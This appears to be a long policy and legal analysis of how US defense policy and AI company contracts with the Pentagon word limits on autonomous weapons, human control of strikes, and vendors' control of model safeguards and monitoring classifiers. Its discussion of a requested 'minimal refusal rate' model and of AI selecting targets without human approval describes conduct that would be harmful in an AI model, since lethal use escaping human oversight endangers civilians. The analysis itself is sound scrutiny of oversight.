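In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of one of the officials who would normally take part in it. The waiver clause covers the review and its checklists but doesn't mention the human-judgment standard or the general testing duties. Those should still apply, though a program could more easily treat them lightly without the review. The clause has no time limit. The defense authorization act for 2025 does require periodic reports to Congress on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved or granted waivers for.

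### Whether a human must control each strike

The directive requires human control of a particular strike only for weapons that skip the senior review. Commanders need specific approval to use a weapon outside the exempt categories or to modify it to work outside them. An operator must therefore select the target of a drone that has no approval as an autonomous weapon, and somebody must be able to stop a ship's gun that relies on the defensive exemption. A unit that reprogrammed the drone to choose its own targets would be violating the directive.

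Any requirement that a human decide on each strike ends once senior officials approve a weapon as autonomous. By definition, such a weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The review process exists so that the Pentagon can approve some of these weapons, and a rule that a human must decide on every strike would make that process pointless. A contract that forbids autonomous weapons only where law or policy requires human control may therefore allow the approved ones.

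Congress has used stricter wording when it wanted human control. In the 2025 act, it affirmed the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Directive 3000.09 has no comparable language for drone strikes.

The directive excludes systems that aren't weapon systems. Suppose a language model ranks 200 sites and an officer approves the list. If engineers built the ranking software into a weapon, the directive would cover it, because semi-autonomous weapons include those that prioritize targets or bring them to an operator's attention. If the software runs as a separate program on an analyst's screen, it can fall outside the directive, even though it can influence more strikes than any one drone.

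The ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020 partly fill this gap. The first requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care, while remaining responsible" for how they develop, deploy and use AI. This is probably the closest Pentagon policy comes to Altman's phrase, and like that phrase, it doesn't specify which person is responsible or what that person must do before a strike.

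Other parts of the government have even less guidance. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic noted in its criticism of the 2023 revision that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has taken part in drone strikes abroad.

### What the responsible person would know

The directive does most to help the responsible person understand her weapon. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment, and must periodically review the training so that operators and commanders know the weapon's limits under realistic conditions. The controls must clearly show which actions the system will take, which actions the operator must take, and how to switch functions off.

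The directive requires weapons to be tested but sets no maximum error rate. Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for behavior nobody anticipated, and check after software changes that the safety features still work. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated, and defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

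There is good reason to avoid a single number, since a mistake rate that is tolerable in the open sea could be terrible in a city. But the officer with the loitering munition would still need a rate for her own valley, or a similar one, and nothing in the text guarantees that she will get it. She may learn in training that the munition sometimes mistakes crane trucks for launchers, but not whether this happens one time in 50 or one in 10,000.

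An officer's power to refuse an order to use a weapon comes mostly from the duty to disobey unlawful orders, not from the directive. US service members must disobey plainly unlawful orders, but an order to use an approved weapon of doubtful reliability is rarely plainly unlawful. The directive gives officers no general right to refuse, but it does tell commanders to use weapons consistently with their testing and approval. That would help an officer who was ordered to use a weapon in a town when it had been tested and approved only for the desert.

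All of this is internal policy. The deputy secretary of defense signed the directive, so the department can replace it without a vote in Congress. Since 2024, however, the department has had to explain any change to the congressional defense committees within 30 days.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 put pressure on this policy but did not replace it. Its order on "any lawful use" concerns what a vendor may forbid, not how much judgment an officer must exercise.

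The strategy leaves out the Pentagon's requirement for human judgment but does not rescind or amend Directive 3000.09, which contains it. Human Rights Watch's claim that the strategy dropped the requirement is therefore wrong if taken literally. Five months after the strategy, the White House ordered an update to the directive, which would have been odd if the Pentagon had already abandoned it.

The criticism is stronger as a complaint about priorities. In a speech at SpaceX that month, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't behave quite as its makers intended. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, quotes him complaining in the same speech about staffing and committee cycles that take months or years. Senior review of a weapon is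 one such cycle, and the strategy's tone could fairly be read as permission to hurry the reviewers.

### Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated version of the directive and required a review every year after that.

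Trump's memorandum has only one sentence of instructions for updating Directive 3000.09. The new version should account for rapidly changing AI, ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and fit the memorandum's general policy. Trump didn't order the Pentagon to either keep or drop the human-judgment standard. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) described the memorandum as ordering a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails, which is a fair description of the whole document, since it also scrapped Biden's own national security memorandum on AI.

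Both sides can find support in the memorandum's general policy. It requires AI systems throughout the national security agencies to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Unlike Directive 3000.09, this would cover a program that ranks targets on a screen, but the corrective action can come after a strike. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, so the power to correct it is supposed to lie with the government.

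The memorandum's passage on accountability is narrower than summaries suggest. The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing an assessment by its fellows Nguyen and Horowitz, describes the memorandum as placing accountability for AI use in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. That is broadly right, but the text says commanders "remain responsible and accountable" for a specific set of obligations, which concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It does not state who answers for a strike that kills the wrong people. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls even the civil-liberties part lip service.

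By early December, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon had not published an updated directive, though it may have issued one without releasing it. Until a new text appears, outsiders have to go by the 2023 version. Some people want the directive changed for better reasons than speed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

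Meanwhile, the department is building an organization to use many more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a follow-up order of 30 November with dates for career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander. The one-page order, as Vincent reports it, has no date for a revised Directive 3000.09. The Army plans to field "autonomous fires" by fiscal 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. If those weapons select their own targets, the senior reviewers will soon have much more work.

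### What auditors found

A rule on testing does little without staff to apply it. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of how the Pentagon carries out its "responsible AI" policy. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 parts of the department about one project each. The projects included tools for recognizing targets, processing surveillance and helping with tactical decisions.

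Six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six responsible-AI tenets.

"Not aligned" could mean that the requirements contradicted the tenets or that they never mentioned them. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) describes the result the second way, as no requirements matching the tenets. An omission would be less alarming than a contradiction, but contractors build to the requirements, so they may not implement a tenet that the requirements leave out.

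Ten projects out of 378 can't show how common these problems are. Some of the 10 were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps toward following the tenets. The answers also don't prove that anybody broke Directive 3000.09, since not all the projects were weapons. The tenets come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, told NPR that they were something the department had signaled it wanted, not an instruction.

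The findings on staff and paperwork are harder to explain away. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the responsible-AI office had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. The council where parts of the department discuss these matters didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Of 64 tasks in the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, the department's plan for putting its principles into practice, 29 were still incomplete in April.

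Directive 3000.09 requires any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be consistent with that plan, and the senior reviewers have to check this before fielding. They are therefore checking weapons against a plan that the department has only about half carried out.

Don Bacon, a Republican congressman and retired Air Force general, complained at a hearing in May 2025 that the department had plenty of principals, or people in charge, but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". His complaint applies to an official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system after deployment. The commander who is supposed to answer for the system's use may be the last to learn that its performance has worsened in the field.

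### The Senate's "ultimate human responsibility"

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a version of the principle into its annual defense bill, S.4784. The bill calls for "ultimate human responsibility" and, unlike Altman's sentence, adds practical duties, including human supervision, means for people to intervene, fail-safes, records of how systems select targets, and a repository of incidents.

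Each of these would add something the bare principle lacks. Supervision and a way to intervene give a person some control. A record of target selection would help an inquiry find out why a clinic was on a target list, which matters to the relatives of the dead as well as to a court. The repository may be the most useful part for future decisions, because officers and testers could learn from other units' mistakes and begin to estimate how often a system fails. It would work only if units reported their mistakes honestly, including those nobody outside had noticed.

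The committee's bill would also authorize a command for robotic and autonomous systems, much like the one Hegseth wants, so the committee wasn't trying to slow the Pentagon's move to autonomous weapons. The word "ultimate" is ambiguous. It could mean that a human has the final say before an attack, or that a human takes the blame once everything else has failed. Supervision and intervention suggest the first meaning, but someone reading the phrase by itself could easily choose the second.

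None of it was law at the end of November. The House passed its own bill, H.R.8800, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, while the Senate bill stalled after a procedural vote on 14 July failed to bring it to the floor. Committee staff were then negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The briefing gives the robotics command and limits on contractors' share buybacks and dividends as examples of unresolved differences. The human-responsibility text isn't among these examples, but the two chambers may still disagree on it. The talks were still going on when Huber (2026) wrote about them on 28 November in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*

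If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and committees led by Democrats start again. The provision could come back unchanged, stronger, weaker or not at all. Its legal form matters as much as its wording, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but would need Congress to change a statute.

### The UN principle and the British rules

In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One, which resembles Altman's wording, is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability can't be transferred to machines. Under this principle, states should consider that responsibility across a weapon's life cycle, from design to use. The principles aren't binding, and countries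 that disagreed about human control could all accept this one, partly because it doesn't require a human decision at any particular point.

In 2023, diplomats sought a firmer agreement and gave a group of government experts a mandate to work out possible elements of one, by consensus, for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. A draft that the group discussed in 2025 referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which would add "control", a word that Directive 3000.09 avoids. But "context-appropriate" would leave much of the same room for argument, and any one member can block a text under the consensus rule. No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, and a new one would bind only the countries that joined it.

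The British defense ministry has tied human responsibility more closely to human control. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires clearly established human responsibility for AI systems and "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" throughout the systems' lives. Rules the ministry issued in 2024 also require its main branches to appoint senior officers for responsible AI.

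Britain doesn't require a person to approve every shot either. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which can mean supervising them in real time or setting limits beforehand. The officer with the loitering munition could comply by choosing her stretch of road and her 30 minutes, as she could under Directive 3000.09. But the ministry would have to define in advance how she controls the weapon, and naming a lieutenant who is asleep ashore wouldn't meet that duty.

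## How contracts word the condition

OpenAI has made three different commitments about weapons, which people often treat as one. Altman's principle is that humans are responsible for the use of force. The company's red line, from its post of 28 February, bars anyone from using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract clause in the same post is narrower, because it bars the Pentagon from using the model to direct such weapons independently where law or policy requires human control.

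Altman's principle assigns responsibility for an attack but does not rule out any weapon. The red line rules out a kind of use regardless of who is responsible, and the clause rules out only some uses of that kind. Altman wrote that OpenAI had put the principle into the agreement, but the word "responsibility" does not appear in the contract language the company has published. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported within a day that his promise did not go as far as Anthropic's red line and stayed close to existing Pentagon policy.

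OpenAI's later statements moved even closer to the Pentagon's wording. In April its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, used the phrase "appropriate human judgment" and credited it to the Pentagon, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026). In principles published in July, OpenAI said it would not support decisions over the use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". This wording covers both judgment and accountability, but "appropriate" is undefined, as it is in Directive 3000.09. On the same day, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) repeated the unqualified red line and called it a contractual restriction.

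### "All lawful purposes"

The clause begins by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", a version of the "any lawful use" term that Hegseth's strategy called for. The vendor's usage policy then doesn't restrict the Pentagon by itself, so any limit on legal uses has to come from another term of the contract. The wording varies between companies (Google's deal permits "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web), but the effect is much the same.

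OpenAI's clause adds that use must be consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) say that "applicable law" repeats "lawful" and that "operational requirements" are whatever the Pentagon's operations require. They also say that no protocols are well established yet and that the military could plausibly claim the right to write them. The protocols might still matter in a dispute if OpenAI could point to one that existed when it signed, but OpenAI has not named any.

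### "Independently direct"

Under the next sentence of the published text, the model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" in certain cases. The text doesn't define "independently" or "direct".

Bloomberg Government reports that OpenAI had already joined a team, led by Applied Intuition, in the Pentagon's contest for voice-controlled drone swarms. OpenAI's models are to translate spoken commands into digital instructions, which OpenAI said fits its usage policy.

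Suppose an officer tells the swarm to search a ridge, and the model turns her words into coordinates. She is still the one directing the drones. Now suppose she tells it to destroy the launchers on the ridge, and the model has to work out which drones should attack which vehicles. The model is then directing weapons in the ordinary sense of the word, though someone could argue that it isn't doing so independently, because she gave the order. The red line doesn't contain the word "independently", so OpenAI would find it harder to reconcile with her order to destroy the launchers. (Google dropped out of the same contest after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.)

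The word "independently" also makes it easy for the Pentagon to comply. If an officer has to confirm each target, the model arguably no longer acts independently, even if she reads very little before approving it.

### "Where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control"

The rest of the sentence limits the ban to cases where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

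The red line forbids every use in which the model independently directs an autonomous weapon. The clause forbids such a use only if law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control for it. Where none of them does, the use crosses the red line without breaching the clause. If they never require human control, this part of the contract forbids nothing.

(Since the red line has no "independently", it strictly forbids somewhat more than *D*. That makes the gap wider.)

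Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate human judgment but, as The Decoder pointed out, doesn't make human approval mandatory before the use of force. If "human control" means approval of each attack, there may be few or no cases where it is required for conventional weapons. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten whose anonymous authors consulted an expert in national security law, comes close to this view and finds no meaningful constraint in the Pentagon's policies.

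On a less strict reading, *H* is not empty. Some weapons are exempt from the Pentagon's senior review only because an operator selects their targets or can stop them firing, and both are control in the ordinary sense. A unit would therefore breach the clause if it let the model choose targets for a drone that had no approval as an autonomous weapon. This reading seems better because the drafters presumably meant "requires human control" to refer to some requirement.

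Even then, the clause doesn't forbid anything that was allowed before. If policy requires human control of a weapon and the model directs it independently, the unit has already violated the policy. The clause does let OpenAI object, which is a real gain because an outside company normally has no way to enforce a Pentagon directive. But OpenAI can object only if it finds out about the violation.

The Pentagon also decides which weapons stay in *H*, because senior officials can remove one by approving it as autonomous. Howard and Versweyveld quote Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who sums up the contract's limits as an obligation to follow the law and the department's own policy, which the department can change whenever it wants.

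The table applies the red line and the clause to the three test cases, supposing that an OpenAI model does the selecting or ranking. (Today's language models would be too slow for the ship's gun, but the wording doesn't depend on that.)

| Use of the model | In *D*? | In *H*? | Red line | Published clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the gun's targets while a sailor can stop it | Doubtful, because of the sailor | Yes, under the less strict reading | Forbids it, read literally | Probably allows it |
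| Picks the gun's targets when nobody can stop it and no senior official has approved this | Yes | Yes | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Picks targets for a loitering munition with senior approval | Yes | No | Forbids it | Allows it |
| Picks targets for a loitering munition without that approval | Yes | Yes | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Ranks 200 sites for an officer to approve | No | Doesn't matter | Allows it | Allows it |

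The red line and the clause differ on the approved munition. Altman's principle allows all five uses as long as someone is accountable for the results.

Neither the red line on weapons nor the clause's ban on directing them covers the ranked list. The contract separately bans using the model to "assume other high-stakes decisions" that require a human decision-maker's approval under the same authorities. The air force would probably breach this ban if it bombed the top 40 sites without asking anyone, because its own procedures normally require a commander to approve such strikes. But if the commander approves all 40 in two minutes, the model hasn't formally assumed her decision. OpenAI's matching red line, against "high-stakes automated decisions", doesn't clearly prohibit this either, as the company's example is a social credit system.

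### The testing sentence, and whether the contract freezes today's rules

The last sentence of the weapons clause states that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment, and cites the current version of Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023. Howard and Versweyveld read the sentence as describing the directive without imposing any obligation. That may be too harsh, since "must" normally expresses a duty. But even if it is a duty, it concerns testing, and a munition that picks its own targets can pass every test and perform as intended.

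The date matters because OpenAI says that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon would therefore have to meet the current standards even if it changed its rules. When somebody asked on X whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of use, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, replied that the company had intended the law at signing.

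OpenAI claims the clause permanently forbids the uses it covers that required human control when the parties signed. Its critics think the clause forbids only those that require human control on the day somebody uses the model, so the prohibition would change whenever the requirements did. The disagreement matters in practice because the White House has already ordered a new version of the directive, which could change those requirements.

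Howard and Versweyveld argue that contracts refer to the law as it stands when the parties act. In one case they cite, a railway gave a couple free lifetime passes in 1871 to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court held in 1911 that the railway no longer had to honor them. The case gives their argument little support, because it shows that a contract can't keep something legal after Congress bans it. The worry about OpenAI's contract is that the rules will get looser, and nothing in the railway case stops a customer from promising to follow an older, stricter rule.

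They also argue, correctly, that the government can't sign away its power to legislate, but a promise not to use one company's model in a certain way takes no power from Congress. The Pentagon could rescind Directive 3000.09 and still keep such a promise.

Their argument from the text is much better. Lawyers who want to fix the law at the date of signing write a "freezing clause", mostly in international investment agreements, and the language OpenAI published doesn't contain one. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court considered a contract that required savings banks to comply with "all applicable" statutes and regulations. As Howard and Versweyveld describe the ruling, this meant future rules as well as those in force at signing. The drafters also knew how to date a policy, since they dated the directive in the sentence on testing, but they didn't date "Department policy"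 in the sentence on human control. A few words such as "as in force on the date of signature" would have fixed the policy at that date.

OpenAI could answer that the dated directive in the same paragraph shows which policy the parties meant. A court might accept that, though it would have to read a sentence about testing as also covering human control.

If OpenAI is right that its contract locks in the 2023 directive, the Pentagon could not abolish the senior review, at least where OpenAI's models are involved, but it could still use the review to approve one weapon after another.

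### OpenAI's best reply

Mulligan made the company's best case in a LinkedIn post that Glover quotes at length. She complained that critics were treating a single contract provision as the only thing keeping the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons. By her account, the Pentagon never asked OpenAI to change how its models behave. OpenAI could build them however it liked and decide what they would refuse, so long as it didn't try to govern operations through a usage policy. She wrote that OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses", had the Pentagon define the relevant laws in the contract, and kept control of its models and its safety stack, the safeguards it runs around them.

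This position is coherent. OpenAI could supply a model that refuses to direct any autonomous weapon, approved or not, just as a truck maker can limit a truck to 60 miles an hour without telling the buyer where to drive. The clause would cover *D* ∩ *H*, and refusals would cover the rest of *D*. The position would also explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI and not Anthropic, if the Pentagon objected to a vendor's veto over operations rather than to a model with limits.

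*All Lawful Use* concludes that none of OpenAI's methods could protect its red lines unless the contract lets its safeguards block some lawful requests. OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over the safety stack, but it hasn't published the term that grants this discretion, which the paper finds odd. The paper also asks what the Pentagon could do if it thought the safeguards made the model worse at something lawful. Altman wrote that the Pentagon "also wanted" safeguards to make the models behave as they should, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026). But the Pentagon may have meant that the models should follow orders reliably.

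OpenAI could also reply that the contract contains the red lines themselves. In a written answer to Amnesty International in June, OpenAI (2026) said that the agreement includes them in addition to a ban on illegal activity. Its spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects them. If the unpublished text bans directing autonomous weapons outright, the gap between *D* and *D* ∩ *H* disappears. But such a ban would fit poorly with permission for "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI introduced the weaker clause as "the relevant language". "Includes" and "reflects" seem more likely to refer to that published clause.

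Outsiders can't check, because neither party has released the contract. Mulligan at first promised a fuller explanation of its terms and then told a user on X that she was not obligated to share contract language, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, told the outlet that OpenAI might know the red lines were fake and want them for publicity, or might understand its own contract differently from the Pentagon. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, was just as skeptical. (Carson co-founded a political committee that Anthropic partly funds, and he commented on a draft of Howard and Versweyveld's article.)

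Some evidence suggests that OpenAI could have obtained firmer wording on weapons. After a weekend of public anger, Altman approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and by Monday 2 March they had agreed on new language about surveillance, as Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* reports. The addition states, "for the avoidance of doubt", that the Pentagon understands the limit to cover tracking Americans with commercially bought data. Critics found loopholes in that too, since it covers only "deliberate" tracking. But it rules out a practice that the government had treated as legal. The weapons clause, which the published amendment left unchanged, has no limit of that kind.

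### What other companies asked for and got

In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic's 2025 contract already had red lines, including a ban on autonomous weapons without a human in the kill chain. He had not seen the contract and relied on public and private sources. He says the version of Claude on classified networks also refused some requests, ran under classifiers and had Anthropic engineers on hand, though he couldn't tell whether the contract guaranteed the engineers' role. If he is right, OpenAI's red lines and safeguards would closely resemble what Anthropic already had, and its published clause on weapons would be weaker. That would cast doubt on OpenAI's claim that its deal has more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's.

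In the talks on a new contract, Anthropic wanted to keep a ban on fully autonomous weapons whether or not the law allowed them. The ban was narrower than OpenAI's red line, because a gun supervised by a sailor who can switch it off isn't fully autonomous in Amodei's sense. But it didn't depend on *H*, so it would have covered a munition that picks its own targets unsupervised, even if senior officials had approved the weapon. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg Government that the compromise Anthropic turned down included some of the company's wording on surveillance and autonomy.

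Google signed its contract in late April. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes parts of it that The Information obtained. The parties agree that, without "appropriate human oversight and control", the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons, including "target selection". The Information had earlier reported that Google proposed much the same language during negotiations, so the Pentagon seems to have accepted most of what the company asked for.

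Google's limit covers "target selection", which could include the ranked list of targets that OpenAI's clause on weapons leaves out. It also doesn't depend on what Pentagon policy requires. But Google's "should not" is weaker than OpenAI's "will not", and "appropriate" again leaves open who judges. The contract also denies Google any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

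The bigger difference is who controls the safeguards. OpenAI says it does, while Google agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. A Google model might refuse to help direct a swarm, then comply after the Pentagon requests a change. Google therefore couldn't give Mulligan's reply, because it can't rely on safeguards it has promised to change on request.

| Company | Uses allowed | Limit on weapons | Control of safeguards |
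|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Anthropic, 2025 contract | Not public in full | No autonomous weapons without a human in the kill chain, according to thezvi | Anthropic in practice, perhaps not by right |
| Anthropic, 2026 demand | Lawful uses with two exceptions | No fully autonomous weapons | Not public |
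| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not", without appropriate oversight and control | Google, but it must adjust them on request |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Lawful operational use | Not public | Not public |
| Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon, Reflection, Oracle | Lawful operational use | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms it gave OpenAI. Google's terms are clearly different, and it is not publicly known whether the other labs accepted OpenAI's.

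The Pentagon can write stricter AI clauses than the weapons clause OpenAI has published. In October it issued model contract language against "woke" or untruthful AI, which gives vendors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that breaks the rules. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that the guidance treats compliance as a material requirement, so the department has grounds to act if the vendor doesn't fix the problem. OpenAI's clause has no notice procedure or deadline, and no publicly available terms on the use of chatbots in weapons set out a complaints procedure as detailed as the October one. The comparison is imperfect because the White House budget office's rules behind the October language exempt national security systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

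### "Minimal refusal rates"

OpenAI's best reply depends on its freedom to build models that refuse. In September 2026, documents from The Intercept's lawsuit suggested that the Pentagon had tried to limit that freedom.

The documents included a version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003, which expanded the 2025 prototype deal. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the contract required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defined Mission Models as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates", but didn't describe the problem sets or the requests that the models should stop refusing.

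OpenAI denied ever agreeing to this. Evans said the document looked like an early Pentagon draft, and that the company had rejected the language and the department had removed it. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Evans's denial is broader, because Bliss's statement would be true even if OpenAI had signed a contract containing the phrase in February and a later version had replaced it.

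The government gave conflicting accounts of whether P00003 was the final version. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. When it asked about P00003, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, blamed "stray voltage or wires crossing", promised a full account and then stopped answering. Days later the lawyer said the document wasn't the final version and the correct one would follow at some point.

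A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003, but not whether that version still contained the phrase. A records office could easily have released the wrong file, and both parties now say that it did. They could settle the question by releasing the right one, but The Intercept reported that neither had. For now it is reasonable to believe that the Pentagon asked for minimal refusals, as OpenAI itself says, and to leave open whether OpenAI ever agreed.

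Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant few safeguards or none. On a milder reading, the model could still refuse requests that cross the red lines and have a very low refusal rate, since few people would make such requests. An air force that wanted help with lawful targeting would need a model that refuses less than the consumer version of ChatGPT, which refused The Intercept's request to prioritize targets for drone strikes. But the definition, as The Intercept quotes it, has no exception for red lines. Under that wording, every refusal to direct an approved weapon would count against OpenAI when the Pentagon judged whether the company had met its obligations.

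The contract of 27 February, which put OpenAI's models on classified networks, has the same heading about Mission Models. The government blacked out all the text under that heading and the whole "System Oversight" section, where one might expect to find any control the contract gives OpenAI over its safeguards. A readable passage provides for OpenAI engineers to help government staff install and use the system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American wars. OpenAI presents its cleared staff as a safeguard, but this passage, as The Intercept describes it, gives them the job of making the system work.

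The papers on Google and xAI have no oversight section. This is weak evidence that the companies' agreements lack one, because The Intercept had not yet received the agreements that put their models on classified networks.

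## What a company can do if the condition is broken, and whether it should have that power

Suppose a drone squadron connects an OpenAI model to a drone that isn't approved as an autonomous weapon, and lets the model choose the targets. That would probably breach the published clause. OpenAI has publicly named one remedy: it could terminate the agreement, "as with any contract". But people at the company would first have to find out about the drone, be allowed to discuss it, and have a way to prove it.

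### From suspicion to proof

If the condition were broken, the squadron would know first, and it has little reason to tell the vendor. OpenAI expects to find out itself through classifiers it runs in the cloud and security-cleared staff who work alongside the users.

Anthropic could see much less. In the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon, Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how it supplied Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security users. Anthropic couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores a monitoring program gave them, and the program couldn't block anything. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare was only a promise in a usage policy.

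Anthropic could therefore learn of a breach only from somebody else, and even asking how Claude had been used was risky. An Anthropic executive once commented to another military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took this as questioning whether the use was proper and cited it in his case for treating Anthropic as a security threat. The court papers don't show what the executive was worried about, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask.

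At OpenAI, a cleared engineer might spot the drone, but she could share classified details only with people who have the right clearance and need them for their work. Her boss and the executives who could end the contract may not qualify. She could go to the contracting officer (the official who manages the contract for the government), the Pentagon's inspector general or a congressional committee, and federal law forbids defense contractors from punishing employees who report lawbreaking on a contract to such officials. She couldn't go to a newspaper, and if OpenAI did end the contract, it might be unable to tell the public why.

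OpenAI would then have to prove that the model chose the targets, that it did so "independently", and that law or policy required human control of this drone. Its own logs might show what the model produced, but it would need the squadron's records to establish whether an officer looked at each target before the drone attacked, and the Pentagon's to establish whether senior officials had quietly approved the drone or waived the review.

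A court might never see those records. In 1991 the Navy canceled its contract for the A-12, a stealth aircraft, and declared the manufacturers in default. They replied that the government had withheld stealth technology they needed. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that judges couldn't settle the dispute without exposing state secrets, so neither side could recover money from the other. A dispute about how a drone picks its targets could easily end the same way.

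### What the contract lets a company do

Under an ordinary procurement contract, OpenAI would file a claim with the contracting officer. If the officer rejected it, the company could appeal to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. A "protest" would not help OpenAI here, because in procurement law that term means a losing bidder's challenge to an award.

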